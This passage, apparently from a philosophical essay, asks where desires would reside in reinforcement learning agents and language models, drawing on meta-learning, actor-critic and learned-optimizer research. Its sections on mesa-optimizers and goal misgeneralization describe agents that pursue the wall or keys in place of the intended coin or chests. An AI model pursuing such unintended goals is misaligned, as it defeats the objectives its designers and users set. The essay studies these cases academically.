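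They also found what they call dopamine neurons, whose activity tracks whether each paragraph of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. When a program generated four candidates for each next step and kept the one ranked best by these neurons' activity, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The name overstates their role, because dopamine changes the brain's connections, whereas the model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, and the researchers' program, rather than the model, acted on the signal.

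In one case, similar signals do affect what the model does next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B played a simple game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward, with the whole history in its prompt. Q-learning fitted its choices better than a version that considered only immediate reward. One internal feature correlated with the temporal-difference error (0.58, where 1 is perfect), and when the researchers switched it off, the model played significantly worse.

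The model had been trained only to predict the next token, so these signals cannot come from feedback training. The rewards were only numbers in a prompt, which the model was instructed to maximize. Demircan and colleagues also ran an experiment without rewards, in which the model predicted the next item in a sequence that wandered between 15 linked points. They again found features that matched temporal-difference errors, this time about which points would come next. A feature in a language model can therefore look just like a reward prediction error and have nothing to do with reward.

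## Agents that learn to learn: outer and inner loops

In Demircan and colleagues' game, Llama adapted its choices to rewards that appeared only in its prompt, while its weights stayed the same. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train networks specifically to learn in this way. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, sets a network's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the trained network adapts to each new task through changes in its activity. As *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the inner loop can keep learning after researchers freeze the weights.

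Unlike a REINFORCE policy, a network with an inner loop receives its rewards as inputs. Its internal activity depends on the reward it just received and affects what it does next.

### One episode with two levers

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, introduced the method independently. Both groups used recurrent networks, whose activity at one step feeds into the next. The network combines its previous activity, $h_{t-1}$, with its last action, the reward that followed and whatever it now observes:

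$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, S_t, A_{t-1}, R_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Training goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a task at random from a family of related tasks and resets the network's activity.
2. The network acts in that task for a fixed number of steps, while its activity carries over from each step to the next.
3. The outer algorithm adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to increase the total reward over all of these steps.
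4. The program picks another task and repeats the process.

The simplest task family is the two-armed bandit. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with fixed but unknown probabilities. In one version that Wang and colleagues used, one lever gives 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and the better lever varies from episode to episode.

Suppose the weights are frozen and the right lever happens to be the good one. An episode might begin like this:

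| Trial | Last action and reward | Probability that right is better | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 0.5 | left | 0 |
| 2 | left, 0 | 0.9 | right | 1 |
| 3 | right, 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 4 | right, 0 | 0.9 | right | 1 |

An ideal learner would calculate these probabilities with Bayes' rule. A well-trained network behaves roughly as if it had calculated them, though nobody programs them in. It tries the left lever, switches after one failure, and stays with the right lever when that fails once.

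Researchers measure performance by regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best lever:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t} (\mu^* - \mu_{A_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best lever's average payoff and $\mu_{A_t}$ is the chosen lever's. The agent in the table loses $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on the first trial and nothing afterwards. An agent that chose at random for 100 trials would lose about 40.

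In another version, each lever's probability was drawn independently from between 0 and 1. After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new levers. Its regret was lower than that of two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than that of the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for such problems. These figures average the best five of 100 training settings, so the method's typical result may be worse. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that about half of its training runs on bandits did not produce strong performance.

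Duan and colleagues tried problems with up to 50 levers and compared total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems:

| Levers | Trials | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins index on the largest problem, but a network of the same design matched the index after being trained to imitate it. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop found.

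### Dopamine as a trainer of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that brains also have two loops. Dopamine's prediction errors would slowly adjust the connections of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the deeper structures connected to it. If an animal faces a series of related tasks, this training would produce a network that learns each new task quickly through its activity.

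They supported the proposal with six simulations of earlier experiments. In one of these experiments, monkeys earned juice by looking at a target on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the rewarded side switched now and then. As soon as the monkeys discovered a switch on one side, their dopamine response to the other side's target changed too, before they had tried it. A simple learner would have to try the other side first. The simulated network reproduced the effect because its estimate of value feeds into the prediction error, and that estimate reflects what it has learned about how the task works.

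Another simulation used a task in which each of two actions usually leads to a different place. Suppose one action leads instead to the other's usual place, and a reward follows. A learner that repeats whatever preceded a reward will take the same action again. One that uses the task's structure will switch, since the other action leads to that place more often. People and rats typically switch, and so did the network, although a model-free algorithm had set its weights. In 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that a model-free system with suitable states could explain similar behaviour. The 2018 simulation reproduced a more detailed pattern, seen in rats over several trials, that rules out one such explanation.

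The network also reproduced Harry Harlow's finding from 1949 that monkeys can learn how to learn. Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to know which object to choose. Fourteen of the 50 simulated networks reached the highest level on an image-based version of this task.

The simulations show that the proposal can explain several findings at once, but they are weaker evidence that brains work this way. Wang and colleagues chose the findings to illustrate the theory, aimed for qualitative resemblance, and mostly treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. They also made testable predictions. For example, disrupting dopamine signals early in training should prevent animals from learning to use a task's structure, and disabling the prefrontal cortex should stop the dopamine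 signal from reflecting that structure.

### Which loop would carry a desire

The outer loop has the learning signal that the reward theory requires. In Wang and colleagues' agents, a prediction error strengthens or weakens dispositions by changing the weights. But in an artificial agent, an outside program runs the outer loop, and only during training, so the outer loop raises the same problem as a discarded critic. The 2018 proposal gives a better case for the outer loop in animals, because the dopamine system is part of the animal and keeps working throughout its life.

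However, if the strength of a desire is how much learning it would drive, desires realized by the outer loop would be very weak. In one of the 2018 simulations, the outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005, while the network's effective learning rate within a task was thousands of times higher, so a single reward could change the next choice while barely changing the weights.

The inner loop satisfies much of Schroeder's definition by itself. In the table, the reward of 1 for the right lever changes the network's activity, making it more likely to choose right again. This change occurs inside the agent and looks like a learning signal. The environment still computes the reward, but Wang and colleagues point out that the network doesn't need a number labelled "reward" and could use any signal that goes reliably with reward, such as the taste of juice. A network trained on that input would represent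 juice, and the representation would strengthen the dispositions that led to the juice. The argument that a standard agent desires nothing would then fail for this agent, because an internal state would constitute juice as a reward.

The desire is more plausibly the frozen weights that determine how the network's activity responds to juice, since these persist between tasks. It could not be the activity itself, because training programs reset that at the start of each task. The outer loop would then have given the agent its desires, which would operate in the inner loop. Even if an evolution strategy had set the weights, so that the agent had no outer learning signal, the inner loop could still meet the reward theory's requirement.

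### Reward as information

The reward input may be only a clue about which task the network is in. Duan and colleagues say that their agent must act on its belief about the task, and the reward does work like evidence in the table, where a 0 from the left lever makes the right lever more attractive even though the agent has not tried it.

In one of the 2016 experiments, the agent had 11 levers and five trials. One of the first ten levers, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The last lever paid one-tenth of the target's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant that the second lever was the target. An agent that ignored the last lever and tried new levers until it found the target would earn about 11 on average. The trained network learned to pull the last lever once and then the target four times, which earns about 20.55 on average.

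In this task, 0.2 and 0.7 are both low rewards, and neither makes the agent more likely to pull the same lever again. The agent uses the amount to identify which lever to pull next. A positive learning signal would strengthen the disposition to pull the lever it just pulled, whereas this input strengthens the disposition to pull one it may never have tried.

Training also determines what the reward input means. Suppose the designer reversed this input throughout training, so that the network received 0 when it earned 1 and 1 when it earned 0, but left the outer loop's reward unchanged. The network could learn the task just as well, and would treat a 0 as a sign of success. A reward theorist can accept this, because the theory concerns an event's effects, whatever number represents it. But the example suggests that the outer loop determines the agent's aim, and that the inner loop only uses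 the input to pursue that aim.

The outer loop also determines what the network infers from a reward. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on levers whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 did worse on independent levers than networks trained on independent ones. The first type of network treats a failure on one lever as evidence that the other is good, which is a mistake when both may be bad. This mistake looks more like a false assumption than an unusual desire.

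De Font-Reaulx could accept all of this and still place desire in the inner loop, because he thinks reward signals are always evidence about value. On his view, the desire would be the network's estimate of how good each lever is. An action theorist would say that this estimate is a belief, and that the desire lies in the weights that make the network choose the lever with the highest estimate.

### Tests that could separate them

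When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input in 2016, the network performed at chance on every bandit task. The network therefore depends on that input, but this would be true whether it wanted the reward or only used it as a clue.

Another approach is to falsify the input with the weights frozen. Wang and colleagues did this in the last of their 2018 simulations, which was modeled on an experiment by Stopper and colleagues in which rats chose between two levers. Blocking dopamine when a lever produced food made the rats choose that lever less, and stimulating dopamine when a lever produced no food made them choose it more. The simulated network received the prediction error as input in place of the reward. When the researchers raised or lowered this input, the network's choices shifted as the rats' had, although its weights could not change.

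The simulation gives a new interpretation of the rat experiment. On the standard account, the altered dopamine signal changed connections in the rats' brains. On the 2018 account, it could have changed their choices directly by giving the prefrontal network false information about reward. But that would also have misled a network that only wanted information, so the result doesn't show what the network wants.

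A sharper test would make the two loops' rewards conflict. Suppose an agent has learned to follow the juice, and the designer then changes the outer reward so that it always favours the left lever, while the agent still receives the taste of juice as input. If the outer loop runs slowly, the agent would at first keep choosing whichever lever gave juice, and over thousands of episodes the outer loop would train it to choose left and ignore the taste. If the agent's desires lay in the outer loop, it would want the left lever immediately but act against that desire for thousands of episodes. It seems more natural to say that it wanted juice and gradually stopped wanting it.

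This favours the inner loop over the outer one, but it doesn't show whether the agent wanted the juice or used it as evidence. To find out, the designer could add a warning light during training that comes on when the taste is fake and the lever has earned nothing. An agent that used the taste only as evidence should ignore it when the light is on, much as de Font-Reaulx's agent ignores a jammed sensor, while an agent that wanted the taste itself should still go for it. Because the outer loop would reward only real earnings, enough training would probably produce an agent that ignored the fake taste. The test is therefore more informative on agents whose training included few fakes, since they would have had less chance to learn what the light means.

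### Rewards and learning rules that an outer loop discovers

An outer loop can also set an agent's reward function, as in Singh and colleagues' search for the rewards that made simulated animals eat the most. In 2020 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues replaced this kind of search with a gradient method that adjusts a learned reward function over many agents' lifetimes. Each agent learns from the current reward function, and the method then changes that function in the direction that would have improved the agent's lifetime score. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned rewards could also teach agents of a different type, and agents in an environment that worked differently. They concluded that the rewards captured what an agent should strive for, unlike a copied policy, which captures only how to behave.

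If the learned reward function is part of the agent, it is a much better candidate for a desire than a designer's scoring rule. It computes rewards internally, it persists, and it can differ from the outside score. For example, it might reward the agent for exploring even when exploring earns no points. Sripada would reply that the lifetime score is a fixed higher-order reward function and still determines the agent's ultimate aims. But the agent never learns directly from the lifetime score, so on the reward theory that score explains where the agent's desires come from but isn't one of them.

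The outer loop can also design the learning rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), the agent has a policy and also outputs a list of numbers for each state, to which the researchers assign no meaning. After each stretch of experience, a learned rule determines how much to strengthen or weaken each action and how to correct the list. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward. Oh and colleagues report that this process produced an alternative to value functions and a rule that updates predictions partly from later predictions, as temporal-difference learning does. The rule was trained only on toy problems but still worked reasonably well on Atari games.

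Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Nature, 2025). Their agent also has predictions with no assigned meaning, but it keeps an ordinary estimate of action values alongside them. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the discovered rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on games that were not used to discover it. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about future policy entropy, which measures how spread out the agent's later choices will be.

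Such agents are hard to fit into Haas's theory, on which desiring something means assigning it a reward or an expected value. The 2020 agent has no part that its designers built to hold expected value, so one would have to work out whether its unlabelled numbers represent it. A number that rises before a large reward may be part of an estimate of value, but it may also just signal that something important is about to happen. A prediction of how varied the agent's future choices will be doesn't look like a value.

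The reward theory has less trouble here because we can identify a learning signal by its effects. Any output of the rule that strengthens an action is a positive learning signal, even if we can't interpret the agent's other numbers. The theory would still need a representation of the thing desired, which a learned rule doesn't provide any more than a hand-written one does.

### Learned optimizers

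*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes another way training could give a network a goal of its own. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible options for one that scores well on some objective. The learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the learning algorithm produces a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer need not have the same objective as the base optimizer.

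In the mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner, training could in principle produce a network that simulates several routes, scores each by how close it gets to the corner, and takes the best. The base optimizer's objective would be cheese, and the mesa-optimizer's would be the corner. Hubinger and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's.

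A mesa-optimizer need not have an inner loop in Wang and colleagues' sense. The corner-seeking network could plan every route without using a reward input, and its plans would be no better in the thousandth maze than in the first. Conversely, the bandit network learns during each episode, but it might do so through a fixed set of responses to past rewards, without any search.

An action theorist would look for a mesa-optimizer's desires in whatever part of the network scores the options. Changing that part would change what the network pursues, as changing the weights that start paths at targets does in the Sokoban network. A reward theorist would say that a mesa-optimizer that never learned from its results had no desires, however cleverly it planned. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish being optimized for something from optimizing for it. Similarly, a network that training selected for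 finding cheese doesn't necessarily want cheese.

### Rewards in a language model's context

Language models have an inner loop of sorts, since the text in their context affects what they do next. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) claim in *Reward Is Enough* that this amounts to reinforcement learning. They gave a model a task, scored its answer, and put the answer and its score in the next prompt, repeating this up to 50 times. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four numbers and scored its own steps. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once when its prompts alternated between asking for something new and asking for its best answer, compared with 49% when it made the same number of independent attempts.

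Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. In another model, they found that 29% of the attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text affects the next word, gave significantly more or less weight to answers with high rewards, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the attention result shows only that the model's processing varies with the reward, or with something else about the high-scoring answers.

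In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested the claim by showing models their earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science experiments. They varied only the scores attached to the attempts, giving true scores, reversed scores, random scores or none. Performance improved by almost the same amount in every condition. Even models given reversed scores, which labelled the worst attempts as the best, did much better than models that saw no earlier attempts.

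One version of the experiment used the same attempts in every condition and tested six models on 60 programming problems each. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over a model without earlier attempts, and 133 improved whether or not the scores were right. True scores did better than both random and reversed scores in only 14. This is a low estimate because ties counted as insensitivity to reward, so a problem that a model solved equally often in every condition could not show an effect. However, the learning curves also suggest little sensitivity to reward.

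They also measured how often one model repeated its earlier answers:

| What the model saw | Repeats of its worst attempt | Repeats of its best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with that attempt's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The scores had the effect expected of rewards, but it was small. Seeing its worst attempt made the model several times more likely to repeat it, even with a low score attached. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, without changing its score, raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt.

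Differences between the two studies could explain some of their disagreement. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models, and say they did not test very large ones or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. Song and colleagues' zero-reward test told the model that all of its attempts had failed, which is different from telling it nothing. For the models in the 2026 study, though, the score does little to strengthen or weaken the dispositions that led to it, so on the reward theory it is a poor candidate for something they want. The networks of Wang and colleagues, whose outer loop had trained them to use rewards, performed no better than chance when the rewards were removed.

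## One component or several

The networks of Wang and colleagues needed two loops to acquire anything like a desire for juice. In simpler agents too, whichever part looks most like a desire on one theory tends to lack something that another part has. This suggests that a desire might consist of several parts together.

### What each view has to show

Schroeder holds that desire is a single natural kind, found where the learning signal arises. To extend this view to a program, one has to show that a single arrangement explains both what the program does and how it evaluates things, and that damage elsewhere in the program hides the desire without ending it, as paralysis hides a person's wish to get up.

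A natural kind can have several components, as a water molecule has three atoms. Schroeder's definition of desire includes both a capacity to represent the thing wanted and a link from that representation to the learning signal. It needs both because, as Aronowitz points out, reward in reinforcement learning is a number assigned to a moment, with very little structure of its own.

On a distributed view, a desire for cheese has four elements: a representation of cheese, a link from that representation to reward, a stored estimate of what cheese is worth, and a readiness to go and get it. Different parts of the agent hold these elements, and no element is a desire by itself. A defender of this view has to explain why the four form one state and how many of them are enough for a desire. If a desire needs all four, a paralysed person who has lost all readiness to act cannot be thirsty, which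 is absurd. If any three are enough, it is hard to see why two would not be.

The elements may also be harder to separate than the list suggests. Aronowitz imagines two friends playing noughts and crosses, one of them for the first time. The experienced player thinks of each situation as a board position plus the running score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The beginner also watches her friend's face for a wince. They will play differently even if they care equally about winning, so a difference in how they represent the game can look like a difference in values.

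### Replacing one part at a time

A thought experiment can show where the theories differ. Suppose the cheese agent learns as Dreamer does, so its actor and critic learn only from steps that its world model simulates. Its world now has two doorways, one leading to cheese, which gives a reward of +1, and the other to grapes, which give 0. The foods may swap sides between episodes, but the agent can see both from its starting position. Once in a doorway, it can only step onto the food there. After training, its critic assigns a value of 1 to the cheese doorway, 0 to the grape doorway and 0.9 to the starting position.

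A twin agent has had the same training with the two rewards reversed. An experimenter replaces one part of the cheese agent with the twin's version and lets learning continue. The experimenter also freezes the new reward predictor, as in the earlier swap. In the last row of the table, the experimenter instead rewires the features so that seeing grapes activates the features that used to mark cheese, and vice versa.

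The column for expected value describes a simple theory on which the critic's estimates are the agent's desires.

| Part replaced | Behaviour at once | Behaviour after more learning | Desires on the reward theory | Desires on the expected-value theory | Desires on the action-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the grapes | Cheese until the predictor changes, then grapes | Cheese until the critic changes, then grapes | Cheese until the policy changes, then grapes |
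| Critic | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Cheese throughout | Grapes, then cheese again | Cheese throughout |
| Policy | Goes to the grapes | Goes back to the cheese | Cheese throughout | Cheese throughout | Grapes, then cheese again |
| Reward predictor (then frozen) | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the grapes | Grapes at once | Cheese until the critic changes, then grapes | Cheese until the policy changes, then grapes |
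| Features that represent cheese | Goes to the grapes | Goes back to the cheese | Cheese, but the agent takes grapes for cheese | The same | The same |

The theories disagree most sharply over the policy and the predictor. If the agent is given its twin's policy, it walks to the grapes every time, so on the action-based theory it wants grapes. But imagining cheese would still produce a positive learning signal, so on the reward theory it wants cheese and has acquired a bad habit. If it is given the twin's predictor instead, it wants cheese on the action-based theory and grapes on the reward theory. Two theorists could agree on every number inside the agent and still disagree about what it wants, so no further measurement would settle which of them is right.

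Replacing the critic barely affects behaviour. Suppose the actor chooses the cheese doorway 99% of the time and both learning rates are 0.5. In the first imagined walk to the cheese, the error on reaching the doorway is $0.9 \times 0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. This lowers the actor's probability of going there to only about 98.99%, because the rule barely changes choices that are nearly certain. Stepping onto the cheese then raises the cheese doorway's value from 0 to 0.5, and the next walk raises it to 0.75. The grape doorway keeps its value of 1 until the actor imagines going there, which happens about once in 100 walks. On the expected-value theory, the agent therefore wants grapes for a while, but this has almost no effect on what it does.

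The three theories agree about the features, and the dispute is over what the features represent. Training preserved them because they tracked cheese. On an account like Shea's, which uses that history to determine what a feature represents, the agent now mistakes grapes for cheese. Someone who thinks a feature represents whatever it currently responds to would say the agent wants grapes.

Other theories lead to different conclusions. Someone who counts the outside reward function as part of the agent would say that replacing it is the only change in the table that immediately alters the agent's desires. On Haas's theory, both reward and expected value count toward what an agent desires, so an agent with the twin's critic would want both foods. Byrnes, who places desires in the reward predictor and the value function together, would probably agree.

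On the distributed view, each replacement puts one element in conflict with the others. Learning then brings the elements back into agreement, unless the experimenter changes the reward function or freezes a part. The distributed view could therefore hold that the elements form one state because they correct one another. But then nothing would make them one state in an agent that has stopped learning.

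The components of a planning agent have more clearly different jobs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a more accurate world model (its model of how the world works) could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Improving the world model resembles correcting someone's beliefs without changing their desires.

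### Disagreement between actor and critic

An agent's components can also diverge without an experimenter making them do so. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

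The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going all 114 times it reached it. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, so neither had learned to go for the coin.

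The claim about the critic is partly an interpretation. In training, an agent touching the wall was about to collect the coin, so the critic's high estimate there was a correct forecast. No training level had anything beyond the wall. Langosco and colleagues reason that an actor consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. This follows only if the actor seeks high forecasts for their own sake, and Marklund and colleagues warn against confusing value with reward in this way. In the experiment, the actor and the critic did extend their training to new situations differently. If learning had continued, walking past the wall would have led to states with lower estimates, and the resulting negative errors would have trained the actor to stop.

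If this agent's desires are in its reward function, it desires the coin. If they are in its critic, it apparently desires the wall, and if they are in its actor's dispositions, it desires to move right. One version of the action-based theory also favours the coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a desire has the function of producing certain actions, whether or not it currently disposes anyone to act. Training reinforced moving right because it led to the coin, so getting the coin is plausibly the function of moving right, even when the agent runs past a coin.

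Langosco and colleagues found a different problem in a maze where the agent is rewarded only for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The policy pursues keys as if they were an end, although under the reward function they are only a means of opening chests.

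### Networks whose parts overlap

The CoinRun actor and critic shared most of their network. In this common design, a stack of layers called the trunk, $\phi$, processes what the agent sees, $o$. Two smaller sets of layers, called heads, then turn the result into action probabilities and a value estimate:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid o) = f(\phi(o)), \qquad V(o) = \hat v(\phi(o))$$

The actor and critic therefore disagreed about the wall even though they received the same features from the trunk.

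Sharing a trunk between the actor and critic saves computation, but the two can interfere with each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the critic's error dominates training, the trunk may become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions. If the actor's error dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one trunk may not suit both the actor and the critic. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor's choice depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on roughly how many parts are left. The critic's ideal representation could therefore be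 the same for a good part and a defective one, and an actor given only that representation would have to treat them alike. Its best strategy would be to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

They then compared agents with a shared trunk to agents with a separate trunk for each part, in 16 video games. The table gives the results for PPO, as changes relative to the amount of information in the shared trunk.

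| Information in the representation | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the present state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

Surprisingly, the separate actor carried more information about value, although nothing trained it to predict value. The actor may have learned from the critic's signals how to extract this information, or the critic may have steered the actor towards situations that contained more of it. Garcin and colleagues' findings support the second explanation, because the actor's observations contained more information about value and the actor extracted about the same share of it as before. So even when an actor and critic share no weights, one can shape what the other represents.

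The two parts may need different representations of the goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compares policies given a description of the goal learned for estimating value with policies that learn their own. The descriptions learned for value were worse for choosing actions, even when the value estimates were reliable. This is a problem for the distributed view, on which the stored value and the readiness to act must concern the same outcome.

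Shared layers also complicate the table of replacements. In a shared network, replacing the critic could mean replacing only its head, which would leave the actor unchanged, or replacing the trunk as well, which would change both the actor and the features that represent cheese. One can still define each part by its role, so that the critic is everything that contributes to the value estimate. The trunk then belongs to both the actor and the critic, but their roles remain distinct, just as breathing and eating are distinct even though both use the throat.

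However, sharing a network weakens one argument against the critic, which is that designers can discard it after training without changing the agent's behaviour. With a shared network, they discard only the critic's head, and the trunk keeps whatever it learned from the critic's training. Someone who locates desires partly in the trunk therefore need not conclude that the agent loses them.

### Whether only whole agents have desires

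Some philosophers would object that only whole creatures want things, not their components. Bennett and Hacker argued in 2003 that applying psychological words to parts of a creature is a conceptual mistake, the mereological fallacy. On their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain region believes or wants something, and presumably the same is true of a critic.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that when scientists apply such words to parts, they mean something weaker, which he called "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the capacities. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor thinks this concedes too much. Scientists often attribute the same capacity to a whole and its parts. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks the word changes meaning. Sutton and Barto proposed in 1981 that their learning model might apply to groups of neurons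 as well as to whole animals, and described both as predicting.

Figdor thinks rotation isn't mysterious at any scale because people are familiar with it and have equations that determine what counts as rotation. She argues that mathematical models of the mind now provide similar constraints for psychological words. Her argument is good when applied to prediction, since temporal-difference learning specifies what a prediction is and how an error corrects it. It is weaker for desire, because the same mathematics contains rewards, values and action preferences, and theorists disagree about which of these, if any, is the desire.

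One can also look for the part that realizes a desire without claiming that the part has the desire. A car is fast because of its engine, though an engine on a workbench isn't fast. Similarly, the cheese agent as a whole might want cheese because of its reward predictor. Butlin attributes goals only to whole systems but still attributes functions to their parts, so one can still ask what each part contributes.

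Proponents of the whole-agent view must also specify what counts as the whole agent. If desires belong only to the whole organism, then Barto's learner, which *AI Alignment and Human Reward* describes as a homunculus inside the mind, cannot have them because it is only a part of the organism.

### Whether the parts need drives of their own

On a more radical view, an agent cannot have real desires unless its parts have simpler ones. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, develops this idea from Dennett's later work and from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's account of how purposes arise in nature.

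The abstract's main example contrasts a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation's employees serve its goal of profit, which stays the same if one of them is replaced. A club's goal is made up of its members' wishes, so it changes when a member joins or leaves. Suppose a walking club has two members, Ann and Ben, who would rate a trip to the moor 5 and 1 respectively, the marsh 1 and 5, the valley 3 and 4, and the town car park 0 and 0. The club could reasonably choose any of the first three, because for each of them no other trip is at least as good for both members and better for one. If Ben leaves, the moor is the only reasonable choice.

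By this standard, the cheese agent resembles the corporation. Its actor is like an employee, because when the experimenter replaces it, the new actor also learns to pursue cheese.

The abstract adds that it is harder to fake the achievement of distributed goals. Someone could fake a corporation's profit with false numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to fool each member of a club separately to fake the achievement of the club's goals. The abstract suggests that this explains why people deny that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cares about winning. AlphaGo's model of the game is complex, but its goal has only a thin connection to the world, and the same may be true of language models.

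It would be easy to program an agent with the structure of a club. A designer could give it one reward predictor for cheese and another for water, and have it reject any option that either predictor's estimates rule out. Removing the water predictor would then change the agent's goals. If that is enough for real caring, it is easy to write a program that really cares. If it isn't, the contrast between clubs and corporations doesn't identify what is missing. *Desire homuncularism* offers an answer by following Deacon, who requires that a system's parts actively work to keep the system going. But the club example doesn't support that requirement, so it needs a separate defence.

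The argument about fakery seems to confuse being easy to deceive with lacking a real desire. A mother who is deceived by letters forged in her son's name still wants him to be safe. A better version of the argument concerns what the goal is about. If false profit figures would completely satisfy a corporation, one can ask whether it wanted profit or only high figures. Several independent sources of information would help settle this, but they could be detectors rather than parts with their own desires.

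In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) gives a different reason for thinking that the parts matter. Designers supply every circuit in a computer with power however well it performs, and a scheduler gives each process its turn. Dennett thinks this, rather than silicon, is why people find it hard to believe that a computer could care about anything. Neurons, by contrast, have to compete for energy and raw materials by being active and influential in their networks.

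Dennett may be right about neurons, but it's unclear how their needs would give a person a desire for anything else, such as a child doing well at school. A designer could make circuits compete for computing time and delete the losers, but it is hard to believe that this alone would make a cheese agent that wanted nothing start to want cheese.

*Machine wanting* looks for wants in something larger than the mechanism they direct. It suggests that in people a behaviour-generating mechanism sits inside a wider neural field, which guides it but leaves it free to deviate and return. The reward predictor and critic are the closest equivalent in the cheese agent, since they guide the actor during training. After training they no longer guide it, and nothing pulls the actor back if it strays.

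### Whether there is a fact about which component

Interpretationists look for desires in the best reading of an agent's behaviour, not in a component. Langosco and colleagues use a formal version of this idea, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed in 2018. Given a path $\tau$ that a system has taken, they compare two explanations. On the first, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. On the second, it is a device, which responds to its surroundings by a fixed rule $d$:

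$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\, \eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Langosco and colleagues tested the method on paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy always headed for the place where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of its path was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about eight million times as likely under the agent explanation. For a policy that wandered at random unless it crossed a route it had memorised, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability that it was an agent was about 7%.

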